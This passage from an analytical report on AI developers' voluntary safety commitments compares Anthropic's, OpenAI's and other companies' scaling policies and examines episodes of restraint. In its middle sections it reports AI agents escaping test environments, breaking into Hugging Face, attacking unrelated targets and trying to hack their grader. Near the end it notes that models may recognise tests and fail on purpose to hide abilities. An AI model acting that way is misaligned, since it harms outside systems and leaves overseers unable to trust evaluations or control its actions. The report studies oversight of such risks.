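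Several duties still apply whatever competitors do, though most require Anthropic to explain itself rather than stop development. It must keep its ASL-3 protections, or stronger ones, to prevent its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report explaining whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding public goals against which it grades itself.

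### When Anthropic must still delay

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its commitments that depend on competitors are in an appendix and cover three scenarios.

| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
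| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

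None of these scenarios covers a careless rival close behind. Suppose three competitors are all about to develop highly capable models, and only two can show that theirs are safe. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it is not clearly in the lead and not every competitor is careful. Yet a promise to stop would restrain Anthropic most in a race against a careless rival.

The standard of evidence also favours continuing development. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to upgrade its safeguards if it could not rule out a danger. Now it has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors. It concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and promises to use its best judgement. A rival could therefore unintentionally relieve Anthropic of the duty to delay by keeping its own progress and safeguards secret.

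If Anthropic is in the lead, it must wait at most until its competitors catch up. Suppose it is eight months ahead and needs twelve months to finish its safeguards. It would have to delay at first, but could resume within eight months, with the safeguards unfinished, because it would have lost its lead. The delay could still be valuable because Anthropic could improve its safeguards without falling behind, and the promise commits it to using its lead that way.

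In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it may also pause in circumstances the appendix doesn't cover, and added that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. That leaves the decision open, so other developers cannot base their plans on it.

### A threshold that keeps moving

In the two scenarios that can require a delay, the obligation to delay depends on whether a model is "highly capable". Anthropic defines this as crossing its threshold for automated AI research, and it has redefined that threshold several times.

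Anthropic introduced the threshold in October 2024. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, meaning two years of progress at the 2018–2024 average rate in a single year. Anthropic estimated that the effective scale of AI training had grown about 35-fold a year over that period, a figure it reached by multiplying the yearly gains from computing power (a factor of 4.2), better algorithms (2.8) and improvements made after training (3). Two years of such growth in one would be roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35 = 1,225).

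In March 2025 Anthropic split this into two thresholds, one for replacing the entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. On 10 February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the decision took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published version 3.0 of the policy two weeks later.

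Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026) no longer included the entry-level threshold. A model now met the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic took to mean within a factor of five. The threshold was also met if AI progress reached double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and automation was a plausible cause. Anthropic specified that progress had to double, rather than researchers' productivity, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double the results.

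In July Anthropic added the condition that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate the company had observed before AI contributed significantly to research. Suppose AI used to advance by 10 units a year and a shortage of chips would now cut this to 5, but AI systems that do research keep it at 10. Progress is double what it would have been without them, which is fast enough under the April definition, but under the July definition it would have to reach 20.

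Anthropic's explanation is reasonable. It wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and progress may stay steady if AI's help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. But the July definition is harder to meet, so any duty to delay may begin later. The same threshold determines when Anthropic must commission an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. A model that does most of the company's research might trigger neither duty if overall progress holds steady.

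Revisions have made other thresholds easier to meet in some ways and harder in others. In April, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons required potential damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since May, potential damage comparable to that of COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Previously, it only had to give significant help to a team with expert support.

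### Who decides and who can change the rules

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether development or deployment should go ahead. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company.

The board and the Trust have more power when Anthropic wants to proceed largely because its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. Both bodies, neither of which runs the company day to day, must then explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

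Anthropic's 2026 revisions strengthened outside oversight in some respects. Since April, the Trust has been able to request external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose when it removes material from a public report. But the July version also lets Anthropic show the full text to as few as 200 employees, where it previously had to show everyone with ordinary clearance. The others still receive a lightly redacted version.

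The rule for changing the policy has stayed nearly the same since 2023. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer now propose an amendment, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Under this rule, the Trust can object to an amendment but cannot veto it. The Trust has a vote on a Risk Report that relies on rivals' behaviour, but the board could remove that vote by amending the policy.

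Anthropic also doesn't have to give much notice of changes to its policy. In 2023 and 2024, it promised to publish changes before they took effect, but it may now publish them on the day they take effect. Someone relying on the policy can check its current requirements but has no guarantee that they will still apply next month.

### How OpenAI's policy compares

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still using it to assess models in September 2026. The framework covers biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would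 meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's commitment comes closer than Anthropic's current policy to a promise to stop unilaterally. But OpenAI writes the Critical standard itself, so it has considerable control over how long a halt lasts. Its managers decide whether safeguards are adequate, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight from a board committee.

OpenAI has treated serious doubt as grounds for action. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

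The framework also includes an escape clause, which AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* described as the provision drawing most attention. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. According to the company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that relaxing its rules would not meaningfully add to them. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

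OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause in two ways. A rival must have released a dangerous system, not just be close to having one, and OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards a lot if the rival had almost none. Outsiders would also struggle to check a claim that doing so adds little risk, since OpenAI would be judging the effect of its own unreleased model.

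*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary from 2025, praised the clearer structure but objected that OpenAI had not stated how confident it must be that its safeguards work. It concluded that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger and deleted the threshold for it. Under the previous version, a model would have reached Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI argued that the risks of persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that a need for society to respond did not excuse the company from responding too.

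In August 2026, as Astra approached the Critical threshold, OpenAI was changing the framework again (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI's statement that month, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited both Astra's abilities and a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face as signs of growing risk. These dangers could well lead to stricter rules, but OpenAI was revising its policy at the time when following it mattered most.

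It is also unclear who at OpenAI now does this work. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

OpenAI and Anthropic both address legal requirements in documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices match laws in California and the European Union. When it published that document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. A regulator could therefore find a company fully compliant with its legal document even though the company had weakened a voluntary promise.

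### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have made similar promises, with different weak points. The table gives the date of each policy because companies often revise their policies. All four companies can amend these without an outsider's consent.

| Policy | What requires a delay | Who decides | Allowance for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A highly capable model without strong enough safeguards, if Anthropic leads or all close rivals are safe | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Duties to delay depend on rivals' progress or safeguards |
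| OpenAI, April 2025 | Missing safeguards at High (release) or Critical (development too) | Managers, advised by an internal safety group | May relax if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model at a "critical capability level" without an approved safety case | Internal governance bodies | Earlier 2025 version made adoption partly dependent on other developers |
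| Meta, February 2025 | High risk (release) or critical risk (development too) | Senior managers | A risk is critical only if the model "uniquely" makes the harm possible |

Google DeepMind requires an approved safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. In September 2025 it extended the requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, a danger that a promise limited to public release would not cover. But in the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

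Meta's promise is the bluntest. Meta must stop development if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough. If the model would only help significantly with such an attack, Meta must not release it. The word "uniquely" could weaken the promise considerably. If a careless competitor's model offers the same dangerous help, Meta's duty to stop might lapse without Meta invoking any escape clause.

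In August 2025 xAI tied the release of its models to test scores, requiring, for example, that a model answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted queries. Such a rule is easier to check than a safety case, but passing the test may be weak evidence of how the model responds to a skilled attacker. The rule also does not apply to development.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky disagreed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones.

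He is right that Anthropic could always amend the policy, because even the first version included an amendment procedure. His claim about the warning fits the policy from October 2024 onwards but is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text. That version allowed a substantial loosening only in response to an extreme emergency, and Anthropic had expressly refused to use other companies' models as an excuse for its own. Someone who took a job there in early 2024 could reasonably have believed that ordinary competition would not release the company from its promise, but anyone who read the footnote a year later had no reasonable basis for that belief.

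Few people read footnotes, however, and Anthropic encouraged the stronger reading. Its statement to the British government highlighted the commitment to pause without mentioning any exception for competitors alongside it. Karnofsky himself conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Anthropic had always kept the ability to release itself from its commitment.

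Contract lawyers distinguish between failing to keep a promise when it falls due and announcing beforehand that one will not keep it. Anthropic's policy change resembles the second, because the company did not train a model that its policy forbade and then rewrite the policy to excuse itself. An early announcement can still hurt people who have already acted on the promise. Under a contract, they might claim compensation, but employees who joined Anthropic because of its policy had no such claim.

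Williams and Freund judged that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. A promise that the company expects to drop misleads anyone who plans around it, including legislators who might otherwise act sooner. They valued the new policy's Risk Reports and roadmap, but noted that both still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. In their view, whether the change is beneficial will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

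Critics argue that candour doesn't fix the underlying weakness, which is that the company can still rewrite its promise when it becomes hard to keep. Thezvi concluded that flexibility was the basic design principle of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so its exact wording deserved less attention than he would normally give such a document. He still expected the policy to have some influence on Anthropic's actions.

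Anthropic's own history gives both sides some support. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of the original goals was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. A revisable rule can achieve that, and Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons. The company also rewrote its promise openly, even though this hurt its reputation somewhat, when it could have quietly ignored it. The wording therefore constrained Anthropic to some extent, but it did so most when the required safeguards were within the company's means, and Anthropic changed it when they no longer looked achievable.

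Companies can have good reason to revise their policies, since the people who wrote thresholds in 2023 could not foresee how models would develop. Legislatures amend their laws too. But how far anyone can rely on a pledge depends on who must agree to weaken it and how quickly the change takes effect. A company could adopt a rule that lets it tighten its policy immediately but delays any loosening by six months, or one that requires a body such as the Trust to consent to any loosening. Anthropic has adopted neither. The board might repeal such a rule, but the repeal would at least warn everyone that a weaker promise was coming.

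## What companies have done when a commitment could have cost them

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times added expensive safeguards or held a model back. These episodes are the best evidence so far on whether a pledge restrains the company that made it, but they can't isolate the pledge's effect, because pressure from customers, governments or the company's own staff might have produced the same restraint. Assessing each episode therefore requires looking at what the policy called for, what the company gave up and what other pressures favored restraint.

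### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that the company could not show to be far enough below a threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic put these safeguards in place when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it explained that it had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

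Some of these were filters, separate AI models that read requests and answers as they appear and block detailed help with such weapons. Others protected the model's weights. For example, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The weights of a large model fill an enormous file, so slowing the transfer gives staff more time to notice a theft.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested an earlier version of the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and found that it increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7 per cent and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. The version for Opus 4 may have needed less computing, but even half that increase would matter to a company short of chips.

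The pledge probably explains much of what Anthropic did, since the company had promised to act even if it was unsure of the risk. In July 2025 OpenAI also acted without definitive evidence when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk under its own framework. But fear of being blamed for an attack could also have led both companies to similar safeguards. Both had written policies, so comparing them can't show what either would have done without one.

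Neither case tested whether a company would stop. Anthropic never had to choose between keeping its promise and releasing the model, because it had its filters ready in time for the launch and had narrowed its security standard that same month.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave up more by keeping its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because it judged the model to be so much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools.

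Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. So Anthropic had some basis for its concern, even if the danger was less uniform than its announcement suggested.

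Anthropic's policy cannot have required the restriction, because it had no threshold for cyberattacks and its firmest promises concerned chemical and biological weapons. Practices that came with the policy, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, may have made the problem easier to see. Anthropic also had business reasons to be careful, since a wave of break-ins using its model would have damaged its reputation and exposed it to lawsuits.

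The cost to Anthropic of withholding Mythos Preview is hard to estimate. It lost sales to everyone outside the programme, but only for about two months. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had also withheld Mythos Preview only from the public, so it could still use the model internally and train the next one.

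This is good evidence that a company will sometimes do more than it promised. But a rival reading Anthropic's policy in March could not have predicted the restriction or known whether Anthropic would do the same again.

### Models that attacked outside systems

In the summer of 2026, AI models under test broke into the systems of real organisations. The most serious case involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, and had broken into Hugging Face during one of those escapes.

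In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the agents in the incident attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the swarm and tried to hack into the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was minimal. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar inclinations might take over much of the internet.

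Other companies had incidents like OpenAI's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covered four cases in which the company's own models broke into outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents.

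None of these four companies' policies makes such an attack on another company's systems, by itself, a reason to stop. The Hugging Face incident was alarming mainly because of what the models were inclined to do, but the companies' conditions for delay mostly concern capabilities. According to Constantin, OpenAI rated none of its earlier models above High for cyber risk, the level at which its framework requires safeguards before release. The agents that escaped were still in testing, and OpenAI had deliberately lowered their safeguards.

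In some ways, an incident would make a better trigger than a test score. The victim has its own records of what happened, so the developer is not the only one who can judge whether the condition has been met. A policy could require that, after any unauthorised attack, the developer suspend the kind of test or training involved until it has found and fixed the cause.

The companies did respond, but they chose how to do so afterwards. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was securing its research environments and expanding its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the written reasoning models produce as they work. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company had also paused some training. Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as though the incident had happened to it, and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded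 evaluators. But he added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

### OpenAI's slowdown on Astra

The pause in training is hard to interpret because OpenAI had a separate reason to slow down. Eleven days earlier, it had announced doubts about Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. This makes Astra the clearest case so far of a company slowing its own development under a published rule.

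OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached Critical, the level at which its framework requires safeguards during development. According to Constantin, the company isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, better protected its weights and began monitoring every run in which the model acted as an agent. It also halted any work on Astra that did not meet these controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

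This was a partial halt, since work that met the new controls could continue. That is consistent with the framework, whose purpose is to make development safe enough to continue. Constantin suggested it might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of its own model's abilities. In June, OpenAI had taken the milder step of tightening its controls as its models approached the Critical level for biology.

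OpenAI never put a figure on the cost of slowing down in August, but the delay can't have lasted long, because GPT-6 Astra was on the market by early November. The model held the record on Epoch AI's index of general capability until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it on 9 November, so OpenAI kept its place at the frontier despite the delay.

Part of the credit goes to the framework, which had defined the Critical level in advance and so made it awkward for OpenAI to get such test results and do nothing. But OpenAI had also just had an embarrassing containment failure, and it would have been reckless to keep testing in the same conditions with a model that was better at hacking. A company without if-then commitments might well have taken some of the same precautions.

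Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote that the leading companies seemed "sort of paused" that August, although they had no formal agreement to slow down. He pointed to a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body to test them. If companies expected to need official approval soon, they would also have had that reason to be cautious.

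Slowing down can also have commercial advantages. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that the companies' talk of pacing might be sincere, but argued that they would also benefit from time to reduce the "overhangs" that rapid progress creates. For example, a company whose customers have barely begun to use its last model loses less by delaying the next one. A slowdown that suits a company commercially is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if slowing down hurt its business.

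### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably its models behave as people intend. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

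Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to help build that model's successors. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

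#### Whether a threshold was involved

Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he attributed the delay to a recent decision to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He was describing a new requirement, whereas an if-then commitment would have applied one written down earlier. The passage also gives no test that an outsider could use in January to tell whether Anthropic had met the new standard.

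One existing threshold, for automated AI research, might have been close. A model can meet it if AI has doubled the pace of progress by the policy's own measures. Earlier in November, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

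METR's figure doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because it uses a different baseline and covers only some kinds of task. Even if Anthropic had crossed it, the policy would have required a delay only if the company also had a clear lead or its rivals were all careful. Amodei wrote that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead unlikely. The delay therefore seems to have been optional under the policy.

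In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called Anthropic's recent measures first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes them, they bind the company even less than its policy does. He also wrote that he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

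#### What the delay cost

If a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up almost half its lead. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic had also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the teams that make its models more capable. The company says the delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

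Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company went public. Share prices move for many reasons, so this doesn't show that investors rewarded caution. But it is some evidence that shareholders don't always punish a company for slowing down, at least when the delay is short.

How much the delay sets Anthropic back depends on what it does in the meantime. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The suspicion is reasonable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that models learn to solve science problems and write code in a later stage, reinforcement learning. Anthropic could keep improving its existing models that way throughout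 the delay.

Rojas's account is evidence against the most cynical reading, since some of the reassigned staff came from the reinforcement learning team. Another commenter argued that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. The stock market listing also matters, because investors can sue a public company that misleads them. That makes Anthropic's word somewhat more credible, but only because states enforce securities law.

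#### How much 14 days would slow down

The waiting period would do little at the current pace of development. Suppose a developer takes 180 days to produce each new generation of models with the help of the previous one. A 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by up to 8 per cent, to 194 days, and a 90-day wait by up to 50 per cent. The actual delay could be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the older model while they wait.

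A fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up. If AI one day cut the development cycle to 10 days, a 14-day wait would stretch it to as much as 24 days, and a 90-day wait to as much as 100. The rule would therefore limit runaway acceleration more than it would slow ordinary progress. Amodei defended it in similar terms, arguing that even a limited delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

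Still, 14 days is only a sixth to a quarter of what Amodei thinks the law should require. The gap gives a rough idea of how much restraint he believes one company can sustain while its rivals have no such rule. This fits Karnofsky's argument for Anthropic's new policy, that a developer should not be expected to give up much of its competitive position alone.

#### How others responded

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called Dario's essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so it favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. By that standard, a six-week delay matters mainly as a precedent.

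In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) was sceptical of Amodei's claim that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times outside pressures that aren't obvious force its decision. That seems a fair description of the record.

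OpenAI had already made its own proposal in November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A developer would commit not to pass each limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This is an if-then commitment triggered by a number, which is harder to dispute than the result of an ambiguous biology trial.

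Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures, which developers rarely share. He welcomed shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One difficulty is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so a developer could make its models much more dangerous in that stage while staying under the limit. The exchange is a promising sign that rivals can at least discuss a common trigger, although neither company has yet given up anything under such a limit.

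### How far five episodes can be trusted

Companies showed some restraint in all five of these episodes: Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, Mythos Preview, Astra and the November delay. Five cases are too few to establish that a developer is reliable, because a company that kept its promises only 55 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of keeping five in a row (0.55⁵). In the earlier game with five rivals, each had to be about 87 per cent reliable for a joint halt to make sense. It would take 22 kept promises in a row to rule out a lower figure with the same confidence.

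Even that calculation is too generous, because it treats the five episodes as a random sample of occasions when a commitment applied. A written policy called for the company's action in only three of them, and all five come from two companies that have built much of their reputation on safety.

The companies also chose to announce these episodes. A developer that slows down has good reason to publicise it, but one that talks itself out of declaring a threshold crossed will probably say nothing. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic suggests that this could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Failures would therefore be harder to find than successes even if they were just as common.

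The episodes were also mild. No company had to stop all training, and none is known to have held back for more than a few months. Each could expect to build the missing safeguards with its own staff and money. A developer would face a much harder case if it needed safeguards it did not know how to build and a less careful rival was a few weeks behind. Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop even if rivals did not before such a case arose, so its conduct cannot show whether it would have kept it.

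### What wider studies of compliance have found

Studies that score many companies on the same promises avoid some of these problems, because the researchers choose the questions and count the failures. The most systematic, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) by Wang and colleagues, covers the sixteen companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, starting in July 2023. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping users to recognise AI-generated content.

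Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and gave each company points for conduct it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected, because it may have had good security and published nothing about it. But anyone deciding whether to rely on the company couldn't tell which was true. The more important limitation for judging a pause commitment is that none of the White House promises required a company to stop development. The companies scored poorly even though keeping these promises would have been far less of a burden than a halt.

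The Seoul commitments offer a simpler test, because companies had promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the last ten days before the summit, which suggests that the deadline prompted companies that might otherwise have delayed. Others published nothing by the deadline and faced no formal penalty.

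xAI did something in between. It published a draft on 10 February and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline as well and published its policy on 20 August. The delay did no obvious harm, but writing a document is about the cheapest thing an if-then commitment can ask of a company.

Broader ratings assess companies' plans and published policies as well as their conduct. For its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that has called for a pause in AI development, asked a panel of independent experts to grade eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers a D or lower.

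The institute's position may have influenced what it measured, and letter grades involve a lot of judgement. But the ranking broadly matches the case evidence, since the companies known to have slowed down or added costly safeguards ranked highest. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping control of systems much more capable than today's. Those systems are the most likely to require a long halt.

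## What outsiders can verify about a company's compliance

Suppose a developer announces that one of its models has crossed a threshold and that it has stopped work until better safeguards are ready. To rely on this announcement, outsiders need to know whether the threshold test was sound, whether any training run the promise covers is still going, whether staff are still using the model, and whether the work has moved to another site or company. They also have to judge the more common case, where a developer announces nothing. Its models may all be below the threshold, or it may have read an ambiguous result in its own favour.

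Outsiders learn about a company's compliance from documents it publishes, reviews it commissions, embedded evaluators, and employees who speak out. Much of this evidence concerns Anthropic, which has let outsiders review its risk assessments since 2025.

### Whether the threshold test was sound

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is 186 pages long and includes some embarrassing admissions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post on the report's security content, noted that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the document very revealing, on the assumption that Anthropic had not silently omitted the worst, which readers can't check. A company also can't disclose a lapse it hasn't found, and Anthropic had not noticed the filter gap earlier.

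A company's first explanation may also be wrong. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

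Even an honest company may lack a good test. In August Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because models scored so close to the maximum on its best tests that the tests couldn't show how much more the models could do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described a similar difficulty at METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached as much as 27 hours. To build a harder test, evaluators need skilled people to spend days on each task for comparison, so the test may be nearly out of date by the time it is ready.

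Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may behave differently in ordinary use, and a model might hide an ability by failing on purpose. In March, METR (2026) made this its main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's August report lists it as a limitation. An alarming result is still informative, since a model can't easily fake an ability it lacks. But an if-then commitment lets development continue as long as the results are reassuring, and this problem makes reassuring results less reliable.

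More access doesn't necessarily settle whether a company has complied. Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), added that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what the evidence meant.

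If outside reviewers with extensive access can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, other outsiders are unlikely to be able to check the company's decision. A threshold that is easier to measure would probably help more than another reviewer.

### METR's October 2026 review

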